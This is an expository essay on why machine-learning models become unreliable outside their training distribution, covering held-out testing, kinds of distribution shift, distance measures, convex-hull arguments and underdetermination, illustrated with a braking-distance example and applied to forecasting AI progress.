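# Why learned models become less reliable far from their training data, and what this means for forecasting AI

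## The training distribution and what it means to leave it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer sets these numbers using examples, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the rules by hand. Spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots all work this way. A model can be very accurate on cases like its examples and badly wrong on others, often with no outward sign of the difference. Forecasts about AI have the same problem, because forecasters fit curves to data from past AI systems and extend them beyond what any system has reached.

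### Fitting a model

Some models are small enough to fit by hand. Suppose a car on a dry road needs v²/200 metres to brake to a stop from v km/h. An engineer who does not know this formula takes two measurements, 2 m at 20 km/h and 12.5 m at 50 km/h, and models them with a straight line, distance = a·v + b. The two measurements are the training examples, each pairing an input (speed) with the right output (distance). The parameters are a and b.

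To choose them the engineer needs a loss, a rule that turns each wrong prediction into a cost. Squared error is a common choice: the gap between prediction and truth, multiplied by itself. Fitting means finding the parameters with the lowest average loss over the examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where n is the number of examples, x_i an input, y_i its right output and f(x_i) the model's prediction. With two points and a straight line the answer is exact. Setting a = 0.35 and b = −5 brings the loss to zero.

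A large neural network has billions of parameters, and nobody can solve for them directly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the usual method, stochastic gradient descent. The computer picks an example at random, works out how the loss on it would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with another example.

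Language models start the same way. Each example is a stretch of text together with the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines this stage, pretraining, as the search for parameters that minimize that loss over a collection of token sequences. Later stages adjust the model, though *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites evidence that many of the finished model's capabilities come from pretraining.

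### What a held-out score guarantees

Low loss on the examples proves little by itself. A model that merely stored every example would have zero loss and no useful answer to anything new. The quantity of interest is the expected error: the average loss over all the cases that the same source could supply, each weighted by how often it comes up. That source is the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training examples come. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce. If the engineer's test track allows any speed from 20 to 50 km/h, all equally likely and always on a dry surface, then dry-road braking from 20 to 50 km/h is the support. (The two measurements sit at its ends, which keeps the arithmetic short.)

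Real training distributions are much harder to specify. Hardt and Recht ask the reader to imagine taking a random sample of spoken English sentences. Doing so would require deciding whose sentences to include, and from which places and years. Nobody has a formula for the distribution behind a large collection of web pages either, so nobody can calculate a model's expected error exactly.

Practitioners estimate a model's average loss on new cases by setting aside part of the data as a held-out test set before fitting, then computing the average loss on that part. Those cases played no role in choosing the parameters, so they can stand in for new ones. The likely error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of held-out cases. With 10,000 cases, the measured error rate falls within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one at least 95 times in 100. Repeated use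 of one test set weakens this guarantee, because people begin to choose models that happen to suit it. Hardt and Recht note that popular test sets are used for tens of thousands of evaluations, although the damage in practice looks smaller than theory allows.

All of this assumes that the new cases come independently from the same distribution as the training examples. Without some such assumption, according to the *Generalization* section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, "we would be dead in the water". A held-out score is a sample average, so it estimates the average for the population the sample was drawn from. It gives no information about cases outside that population. If the engineer checks the line against fresh test drives between 20 and 50 km/h, its predictions will be off by 0.75 m on average and never by more than 1.13 m. A million more drives on the same track would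 only make the estimate of the average error more precise.

The way the data are split therefore determines what a held-out score measures. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, began as two separate sets. According to Hardt and Recht, US Census Bureau employees wrote the digits meant for training, and high-school students wrote those meant for testing. MNIST's creators shuffled the two sets together before splitting them again, so a held-out score on MNIST estimates accuracy on that mixture of writers. The original split would have been a harder test because it would have measured whether a model trained on the employees' handwriting could read the students' handwriting.

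New test data can differ from the original distribution even when people try to reproduce it. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, by following the original procedures, and every model they tried lost a substantial amount of accuracy. The models that did better on the old tests still did better on the new ones, so the old scores remained useful for ranking models, but they were too high as estimates of accuracy on the new images. Hardt and Recht conclude that generalization in the textbook sense means doing well on "more data from the same source", and that there is no good reason to expect a model to do as well on data from elsewhere.

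### Commoner cases and new cases

Cases are out-of-distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training examples did. That description covers two quite different situations.

Sometimes only the frequencies of different kinds of input change. Suppose night-time photographs make up 1% of an image classifier's training distribution, and the classifier gets all of them wrong and all other photographs right. Its error rate on that distribution is 1%. If a security firm then installs it at a site where 30% of the pictures are taken at night, the error rate rises to 30%.

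That is a bad result, but a bounded one. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, give the standard guarantee. If no event becomes more than κ times as likely in use as it was in training, and the right answer for each input stays the same, then

$$\text{expected loss in use} \;\le\; \kappa \times \text{expected loss in training}$$

In the security firm's case, κ is 30 and the error rate equals the limit. A held-out set of 10,000 images would have contained about a hundred night-time photographs, and scoring them separately would have revealed the failure.

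More training data can offset this kind of change. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves a version of the classical guarantee that applies when the distribution in use differs from the one in training. Roughly, if the cases that matter in use were up to thirty times rarer in training, somewhat more than thirty times as many training examples are enough for the same accuracy.

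Now suppose the training collection contained no night-time photographs, because the cameras switched off at dusk. No finite κ covers an event that goes from impossible to possible. Once such new cases make up a larger share of the photographs than the error rate one is willing to accept, the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues requires infinitely many examples. A larger held-out set doesn't help, because it comes from the same cameras. Netanyahu and colleagues warn that a neural network can then perform arbitrarily poorly unless its designers build in some further knowledge of the problem.

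The lack of a guarantee outside the training distribution does not mean that a model will fail there. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. A new photograph with a yellow pixel in that corner lies outside the support of the training distribution. Few people would expect the network to start calling cats dogs, but the classical theory does not rule it out. Whether the network classifies the new photograph correctly depends on which features it learned to rely on, and its score on red-cornered photographs does not reveal which those are.

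### Interpolation and extrapolation

Prediction at new points inside the support is interpolation, and prediction at points outside it is extrapolation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, use the support as the boundary in this way, and define extrapolation error as the expected loss over cases beyond it. For the engineer's line the two look like this:

| Speed (km/h) | Line (m) | True distance (m) | Error of the line (m) |
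|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (measured) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 35 | 7.25 | 6.1 | 1.1 too long |
| 50 (measured) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 80 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 9 too short |
| 130 | 40.5 | 84.5 | 44 too short |

The line slightly overestimates the distance needed to stop at 35 km/h, but at 130 km/h a driver would need more than twice the distance it predicts. Measurements between 20 and 50 km/h would not have revealed an error that large, because the line is never off by more than 1.13 m in that range.

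The line is wrong at 130 km/h because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If it had grown by 0.35 m for each extra km/h, the same line from the same two measurements would have been exact at every speed. The engineer's wrong assumption about the shape caused little error when interpolating between 20 and 50 km/h, since a short piece of a gentle curve is nearly straight, but it made the extrapolation unreliable.

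Driving at an untested speed is only one way to leave the support. All the test drives were on dry roads. On a wet road with half the grip, the braking distance doubles, so a car at 35 km/h needs 12.25 m, but the line still gives 7.25 m. That 5 m error is more than four times the largest that testing could have found, even though the speed is in the middle of the tested range. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) coins "hyperpolation" for cases like this, where the prediction is in a direction in which the data never varied, and keeps "extrapolation" for going further in directions in which they did. If the support is the boundary, both count as extrapolation. Ord adds that none of the three has a unique right answer without assumptions such as smoothness or simplicity.

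A rival, purely geometric definition draws the boundary at the convex hull of the training points, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. The two definitions agree for a single input such as speed, where the hull is the interval from 20 to 50, but they diverge when each case consists of many numbers, as an image does. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. The number of examples needed before a new point is likely to land inside the hull grows like 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. The paper also reports that when real images, the MNIST digits, were reduced to 10 numbers each, 83% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. That share fell to 12% with 20 numbers and to zero with 30.

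A full MNIST image has 784 pixels. By the hull definition, then, practically everything an image classifier does is extrapolation, including the large majority of cases it gets right, and the label stops being useful as a warning. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) makes a related point about where the data lie: a point just outside the hull but close to known examples can be easier to predict than a point inside it where examples are sparse. The same study still expects points outside the hull to be harder in most practical cases, which seems a fair rule for data with a few inputs and a poor one for images. (Some papers also say that a model "interpolates" when its training loss is zero. That usage has nothing to do with where new cases fall.)

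The support is a better boundary than the hull, but leaving it doesn't always make a model less accurate either. Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, fitted a standard neural network to two small problems and tested it on inputs outside the training range. On a wave-shaped curve, the average squared error rose from 0.00021 inside the range to 2.37 outside, roughly an 11,000-fold increase. The other problem was to predict one air-quality sensor's reading from another's, with the high readings kept out of training. There the error fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Presumably the relation between the two sensors stays much the same at high readings, with less scatter, whereas a network that has matched a few waves won't necessarily produce the next one. These two toy problems show that error can rise or fall outside the support, but not how often each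 happens.

A forecast of AI progress has the same parts as the engineer's line. The examples are past AI systems. The input is the computation used to train each one, its release date, or the kind of task it faced, and the output is some measure of performance. The forecaster chooses a shape of curve, fits its parameters to the record, and reads off a value for a system that used more computation, came out later, or faced a different kind of task than any in the record. Setting aside a few past systems at random and predicting them from the rest tests the curve within the range of the record, like testing the engineer's line between 20 and 50 km/h. When the input is the release date, every forecast is an extrapolation, because future dates lie outside that range.

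## Kinds of distribution shift and how distance is measured

The engineer's line failed both at untested speeds and on a wet road at a familiar one. Statisticians sort such cases by asking which part of the joint distribution has changed. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input x and right output y, and it factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

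The factor p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes the distribution of outputs for a given input. In the other factoring, p(y) describes how often each output occurs, and p(x | y) describes the distribution of inputs for a given output.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons. Cartoons look different from photographs, but what counts as a cat is the same in both.

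Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January the classifier flags 5% of patients. If this is label shift, pneumonia has become more common but still looks the same on an X-ray.

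Label shift usually changes p(y | x) as well. Suppose the clinic model's only input is whether the patient coughs, and that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough, but only 10% of other patients do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, as in August, a patient with a cough has a 0.9% chance of having it. When 5% do, as in January, the chance is 32%. A model that learned the August figure would badly understate the risk in January.

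Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a translation system that learned one region's word will be wrong in another. The wet road is also concept shift if the engineer records only speed, because the same speed now goes with a longer stopping distance. If the engineer also records the road surface, the same event is covariate shift, because wet roads now sometimes appear in the inputs where they never did before, while the law that links speed, surface and stopping distance has not changed.

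Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that concept shift is ill-defined where old and new inputs don't overlap. At an input the training distribution never produces, p(y | x) could be anything. The engineer has no stopping distances from the test track at 80 km/h, so there is nothing to compare a new one with. Real shifts also mix the kinds. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for many common tasks, and analyses a combination of the two.

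### What new inputs reveal without new labels

Covariate shift can be detected without labels, because a change in p(x) shows up in the inputs alone, given enough of them. This is useful because labels, the correct outputs for new cases, are often slow or expensive to get. The clinic receives new X-rays anyway, but it would need a doctor to diagnose each patient to label them.

Label shift can be detected too, under three conditions. The inputs for each label must look as they did before, every label that occurs in use must have occurred in training, and the classifier must respond differently to different labels. Lipton and colleagues prove that the frequencies of the classifier's predictions then change exactly when p(y) does. The new p(y) can also be calculated from those frequencies, without new labels. Suppose a clinic flags everyone with a cough, and 90% of patients with pneumonia have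 a cough, as do 10% of the others. If π is the share of patients with pneumonia, the clinic flags a share 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π). If it flags 14% of patients, π is 5%.

Pure concept shift changes the correct labels without changing the distribution of inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of all cats becoming "dogs" overnight and all dogs becoming "cats". The photographs are the same as before, but the labels a model learned for them are now wrong. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) states the general rule that if p(y | x) changes between two periods but p(x) does not, comparing unlabelled data from the two periods cannot reveal the change.

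Even when a shift shows up in the inputs, its type can be hard to identify. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), under that paper's assumptions, the data alone are not enough to determine whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred. Suppose the share of the clinic's patients who cough rises from 10% to 14%. There may be an epidemic, in which case a coughing patient now has a 32% chance of having pneumonia. Or a nearby pharmacy may have started sending its coughing customers to the clinic, in which case the chance is still 0.9%. Knowing what causes what can help. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the output, as speed causes stopping distance, and label shift when the output causes the input, as pneumonia causes coughing.

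### Distances between distributions

Several measures quantify how far the new inputs are from the old ones. Let P be the old distribution, with density p, and Q the new one, with density q.

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event A:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac12\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all.

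The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the new data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra cross-entropy loss from assigning the old probabilities to new data. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number.

The Wasserstein distance treats each distribution as a pile of earth. It is the least average distance one has to move the earth to turn one pile into the other:

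$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-z\|$$

where γ ranges over all ways of pairing old inputs x with new inputs z.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a similarity score k, for example k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. With x and x′ two independent old inputs, and z and z′ two independent new ones,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z)$$

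This distance is large when inputs resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble inputs from the other distribution. Estimating it requires only an average over pairs of inputs.

A more hands-on method is to mix equal numbers of old and new inputs, train a classifier to tell which is which, and measure its error on held-out cases. An error of 50% means the classifier found no difference. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting classifiers' mistakes, proves that the two error rates of the best possible test add up to 1 minus the total variation (TV), so its average error here is (1 − TV)/2. A real classifier can't have a lower error than that, so its error gives a lower limit on TV.

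Two normal distributions with variance 1, the old one (P) centred on 0 and the new one (Q) on δ, show how the measures differ. The log ratio log(q/p) is δx − δ²/2. Since x averages δ over the new data, the divergence is δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2. The densities cross at δ/2, so the event that best separates the distributions is x > δ/2. Its probability is Φ(δ/2) under Q and 1 − Φ(δ/2) under P, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The total variation is the gap between these probabilities, 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. The Wasserstein distance is δ, because moving every point by δ turns the old distribution into the new one, and no other way of doing so moves the points less on average.

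| δ | Kullback-Leibler | Total variation | Best classifier's error | MMD | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 31% | 0.42 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.87 | 6.7% | 0.95 | 3 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.00003% | 1.07 | 10 |
| 20 | 200 | 1.00 | practically 0 | 1.07 | 20 |

Total variation, MMD and the classifier's error hardly change once the distributions have separated, so they are good for detecting a difference but poor for measuring how far apart the distributions are.

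When inputs consist of many numbers, small differences between old and new data add up. If each of 784 independent pixels shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, the means lie 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier can then tell old from new data with an error rate of only 8%, compared with 48% using a single pixel. A classifier may therefore separate the two almost perfectly using faint differences that are irrelevant to the task. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared detection methods on several datasets with artificial shifts of different sizes. The best detector ran statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier. Classifiers that separate old from new data were more useful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful.

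### When the new data fall outside the old support

Suppose that in use 1% of drives are at exactly 51 km/h, while the rest are spread evenly from 20 to 50 km/h as on the engineer's test track. The total variation is 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is 0.16 km/h, since 1% of the probability has to move 16 km/h on average. But KL(Q‖P) is infinite. At 51 km/h the old density is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and no amount of agreement elsewhere can make up for that. (In the other direction, the divergence is only about 0.01.)

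An infinite value correctly indicates that the old data provide no guarantee at 51 km/h, but it doesn't show how far away the new data are, because it would also be infinite at 510 km/h. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on training image generators, illustrates this with distributions on two parallel lines. As the lines move together, the Wasserstein distance shrinks steadily to zero, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence stays infinite until they coincide.

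Chen and Xia use a variant of the Wasserstein pairing to define concept shift even where the supports don't overlap. They match each new input with old inputs, mostly nearby ones, and average the difference between the outputs. But this definition doesn't distinguish a new rule from the old rule applied to new inputs, which is the distinction that matters for extrapolation. For example, if all the old drives were at 50 km/h and all the new ones are at 80 km/h, the concept shift is 19.5 m, the difference between stopping distances of 12.5 m and 32 m, even though the law of braking is the same.

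### Distance for a single case

A user often wants to know whether one particular input is far from the training data. The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest training example,

$$d(x) = \min_i \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|$$

where φ(x) is whatever list of numbers represents the input. It may be the raw pixels. More often it is a learned feature space, meaning the values that a trained network computes in one of its last layers before giving an answer.

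The Mahalanobis distance instead compares the input with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training features:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the training mean in standard deviations, separately for each direction. If the training features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a one-unit step from the mean is 0.1 standard deviations in the first direction and 10 in the second. If the training data never varied in some direction, such as road wetness when every example came from a dry road, any step in that direction is infinitely far.

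Mahalanobis distance and distance to the nearest training example can disagree. If the training data form two separate clumps, a point halfway between them can lie at the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero even though no training example is near it. For classifiers, the usual remedy is to compute the Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and take the smallest.

### Why the convex hull is a poor definition of "far"

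Balestriero and colleagues found that in high dimensions, almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training set. Checking whether a point is inside the hull therefore separates few points from the rest, though it seems to avoid such choices. A point is outside the hull if it lies beyond every training example in at least one direction, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has many directions. Volume also concentrates near the surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so nearly every new point is close to the edge, with few examples beyond it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already reached the same conclusion, even for new data from the training distribution.

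The theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite gives far too low a figure for the number of examples needed. At about 2^(d/2) points in a d-dimensional ball, some point in the sample first lands inside the hull of the others. For a new point to probably land inside, the hull must fill most of the ball, which takes roughly d^(d/2) points, according to a result quoted in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020). At 100 dimensions, that is about 10^100 examples rather than 11 trillion. For a cube, the figure is about 2.14^d, or 10^33. The correction strengthens the argument, since no dataset comes near either number.

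Images may not vary in hundreds of independent ways, and a trained network may represent them by a few meaningful features, so Balestriero and colleagues tested the features of a network trained on ImageNet. They picked 30 of its 512 features at random and found only 14% of MNIST test images inside the hull of the training images, 1% for ImageNet and none for CIFAR. They also showed that new points can fall outside the hull even when the data vary in only one way, if the data lie along a curve that bends through many dimensions.

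The engineer's data can illustrate this with only two dimensions. Suppose the engineer records each speed together with its square, so that 20 km/h becomes (20, 400) and 50 km/h becomes (50, 2500). The hull of these two points is the straight line segment between them, and its midpoint is (35, 1450). A drive at 35 km/h is at (35, 1225), which is outside the hull. More measurements don't help, because the curve bends everywhere and so every new speed lies outside the hull of any finite set of other speeds. Even with measurements at 35.00 and 35.01 km/h, a drive at 35.005 km/h would count as extrapolation.

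Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used a similar example to argue that Balestriero and colleagues had looked in the wrong space. He compressed the 128 features of small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and found that eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve their accuracy. In the compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points appear to lie inside the hull when they don't. For example, no corner of a cube lies inside the hull of the others, but common methods of reducing the corners to two dimensions don't preserve this property.

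Both papers reject hull membership as a guide to accuracy, though they disagree about the geometry. When Bonnasse-Gahot represented each image with 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, which allowed a direct comparison. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify a test image correctly, and hull membership did not reliably improve the prediction. Some distance measures failed for the weakest networks. Because the test images came from the same collections as the training images, the experiment is good evidence about gaps within familiar data, though weak evidence about inputs unlike that data.

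### Distance depends on the representation

How far a new case lies from the training data depends on how the inputs are represented, and no representation is neutral. When the engineer uses speed as the input, 130 km/h lies above the tested range by 2.7 times the range's width, but when the engineer uses the square of the speed, it lies above by 6.9 times the width. Yet a straight line through the squared speeds, fitted to the same two measurements, gives distance = 0.005·v², which is exact at every speed, so the prediction is perfect in the representation that puts the new case further away.

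Forecasts of AI involve the same choice. Suppose past systems used between 10^20 and 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and the forecast is for a system that will use 10^28. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the new system is beyond the largest past system by a third of the range of past systems, but on an ordinary scale it is beyond by 99 times the range. A forecaster who calls this a short step assumes that multiplying computation by the same factor has a comparable effect each time.

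Changing how inputs are represented can even bring a distant case partly within the range of the training data. Netanyahu and colleagues describe each new input as a known example plus a difference. The speed 80 km/h is outside the engineer's range, but it equals 50 + 30, and both a speed of 50 and a difference of 30 between two speeds occur within it. The model then has to combine familiar parts in a new way, which they prove is possible if the answer depends on the two parts in a sufficiently simple way. The method does not extend to 130 km/h, which would require a difference of 80, because no two test speeds are that far apart.

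A representation that drops information makes distances too small. An engineer who records only speed will find no difference between dry and wet drives at 35 km/h. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes the same problem for text. A language model turns a passage into a list of numbers, which loses some of what a reader would notice. Other relevant facts, such as who wrote or labelled the passage, may never have been in the text. Comparing old and new texts through those numbers can therefore miss part of the shift and overestimate how well the model will perform.

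### Language models with secret training data

All of these measures need the training data or a sample of it, and most developers of leading language models don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't look up the training example nearest to a new question. Having the data wouldn't be enough, because a question can be close to a training example in wording but far from it in method. The training example closest in method to an algebra problem about trains may be a problem about water tanks. Researchers who have the data can choose a measure that suits the task, as one study of program synthesis did by measuring distance to the training programs.

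Researchers who cannot see a model's training data use proxies to estimate how far a question is from it. One proxy is the date the question was written. A question written after the developer stopped collecting data cannot be in the training data, although it may closely resemble thousands that are. Another proxy is overlap with public collections of web text, which researchers assume are similar to the training data. Searches for shared runs of words miss paraphrases and translations, and a text that is absent from the public collections may still be in the training data.

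A third proxy is the model's loss on a passage, if the developer gives access to the probabilities. Text to which the model assigns low probability is presumably unlike its training data. But a random telephone number is improbable even in an ordinary sentence, and a question in everyday words can be highly probable yet require unfamiliar reasoning. Researchers also change the numbers or rules of well-known problems. They then know how the new problem differs from the common version, but not whether the training data already contained the new one.

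## Why the training data cannot settle what happens outside their range

Distance measures show how far a new case is from the training data, but not the right answer for that case. The engineer's straight line and the true square law both fit the two measurements exactly, yet they differ by 44 m at 130 km/h. When several rules fit the same data equally well but disagree elsewhere, the problem is called underdetermination. The argument that every learned model faces this problem has three premises.

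1. Many rules fit any finite set of data to within a given tolerance.
2. Outside the range of the data, those rules can disagree by any amount.
3. No test that uses only data from inside the range can reliably tell them apart.
4. So when a model makes a prediction outside the range, its inductive bias decides which rule it follows. Inductive bias means the assumptions, built into a model or its training, that decide how it continues a pattern beyond the data.

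Premises 1 and 2 are plain mathematics. Premise 3 holds only under certain conditions.

### Rules that agree inside the range and disagree outside it

Every rule of the form

$$\text{distance} = \frac{v^2}{200} + c\,(v-20)(v-50)$$

passes through both of the engineer's measurements, because the added term is zero at 20 and at 50 km/h. Setting c = 0 gives the true law, and c = −0.005 gives the straight line. At 130 km/h the added term equals 8,800c, so c = 0.005 predicts 128.5 m and c = 1 predicts almost 9 km. An exact third measurement at 35 km/h would rule out every value of c except zero. But the engineer could then multiply the added term by (v − 35) and have a new family of rules that fit all three measurements, and the same trick works for any finite number.

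*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) uses a more natural pair of rules, x² and 4^(x−1). They are equal when x is 1 or 2, and differ by no more than 0.27 in between.

| x | x² | 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 256 |
| 10 | 100 | 262,144 |

In one experiment, researchers generated noisy data from x² between 1 and 2 and fitted two straight lines. One related log y to log x, which assumes a power law, and the other related log y to x, which assumes an exponential. Inside the range, the average error was 1.0% of the average true value for the power law and 3.2% for the exponential. Between 2 and 10, the errors were 3.2% and more than 9,999%. When the data came from 4^(x−1) instead, the error outside the range was 12.8% for the exponential and 99.8% for the power law. Both times, the right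 assumption also had the lower error inside the range, but only by about two percentage points, which did not indicate how large the difference would be outside it.

### How well data from inside the range can separate two rules

Suppose someone knows that one of two rules produced the data and has to work out which. There are n measurements, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and ε is the root-mean-square gap between the two rules over the training distribution. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for any method of deciding, the chance of a right answer under at least one of the two rules is no higher than

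$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The reasoning is geometric. Each rule predicts a list of n numbers, and if we treat the lists as points in n-dimensional space, they lie about √n·ε apart. The best method picks whichever list is closer to the measurements. It goes wrong when noise carries the measurements more than halfway from the right list towards the wrong one, and the noise in that direction has standard deviation σ. Held-out loss and cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest) are both methods of deciding from in-range data, so the limit applies to them too.

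With a gap of ε = 0.01, noise of σ = 0.1 and 100 measurements, the limit is Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. It rises to 0.84 with 400 measurements and to above 0.99 with 2,500. Premise 3 therefore holds when the noise is much larger than the gap, but weakens as data accumulate. For x² and 4^(x−1) the gap is about 0.19, and Aguilar and colleagues used noise of 0.2, so the limit is already about 0.99 with 25 measurements. They acknowledge that their bound does not meaningfully constrain any test in this experiment.

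Enough data from inside the range will separate any two given rules that differ there, but some rivals do not differ there at all, so no amount of such data will eliminate every rival. Suppose the car's brakes overheat when it stops from above 50 km/h, adding half a metre to its stopping distance for every km/h over 50. The distance then follows v²/200 exactly up to 50 km/h, but at 130 km/h it is 124.5 m instead of 84.5 m. Here ε is zero, so the limit is 0.5 whether the engineer makes a hundred test drives below 50 km/h or a billion.

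### The same data, continued in different ways

Several rules fit the training data, but a model gives only one prediction, so something besides the data must determine it. Aguilar and colleagues isolated one such influence, the form of a network's inputs. They trained a network on one cycle of the wave sin(x), from −π to π, and tested it on the next cycle. One version received x itself, and an otherwise identical version received sin(x) and cos(x), which repeat every cycle. Both had an average error of 0.3% inside the training range. On the next cycle, the error was 155.9% with the raw input and 0.3% with the periodic inputs.

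The second network had a large advantage because one of its inputs was already the right answer, but it did not show up in the in-range scores. Every x in the new cycle has the same sine and cosine as some x in the old one, so the network never had to extrapolate in that representation.

Pretraining can supply an inductive bias too. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other time series, one cycle of a sine wave, and it continued the wave with an error of 8.9%. They then gave it values from a ninth-degree polynomial that stays within 0.007 of the sine over that cycle but climbs to about 796 by the end of the next, where the sine is zero. TimesFM again forecast a wave, which was 9.5% off the sine and 99.8% off the polynomial that had produced the data. Presumably its training series contained many repeating patterns and few such polynomials, giving it a bias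 that is reasonable for most users but wrong for this polynomial.

### Networks that score the same and behave differently

Even the random choices made during training can affect what a network does outside the range of its training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting values of the parameters. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones compared with the other copies.

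The variation between copies matters more here than the drop in accuracy. If the training images had determined a single wrong rule, all 50 copies should have failed in much the same way. Instead, the images were consistent with more than one rule, and the random seed helped determine which one each copy learned. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They also found it in a linear model, so it is not peculiar to neural networks. They built 1,000 versions of a genetic score for eye pressure, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The versions did about equally well on British patients, but their ranking there was only weakly related to their ranking on patients of other backgrounds (a correlation of 0.135).

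Newer and larger models show the same effect. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model with two billion parameters to 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, using six random seeds. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the examples. On held-out audiobook recordings, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many different speakers, they spanned 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice.

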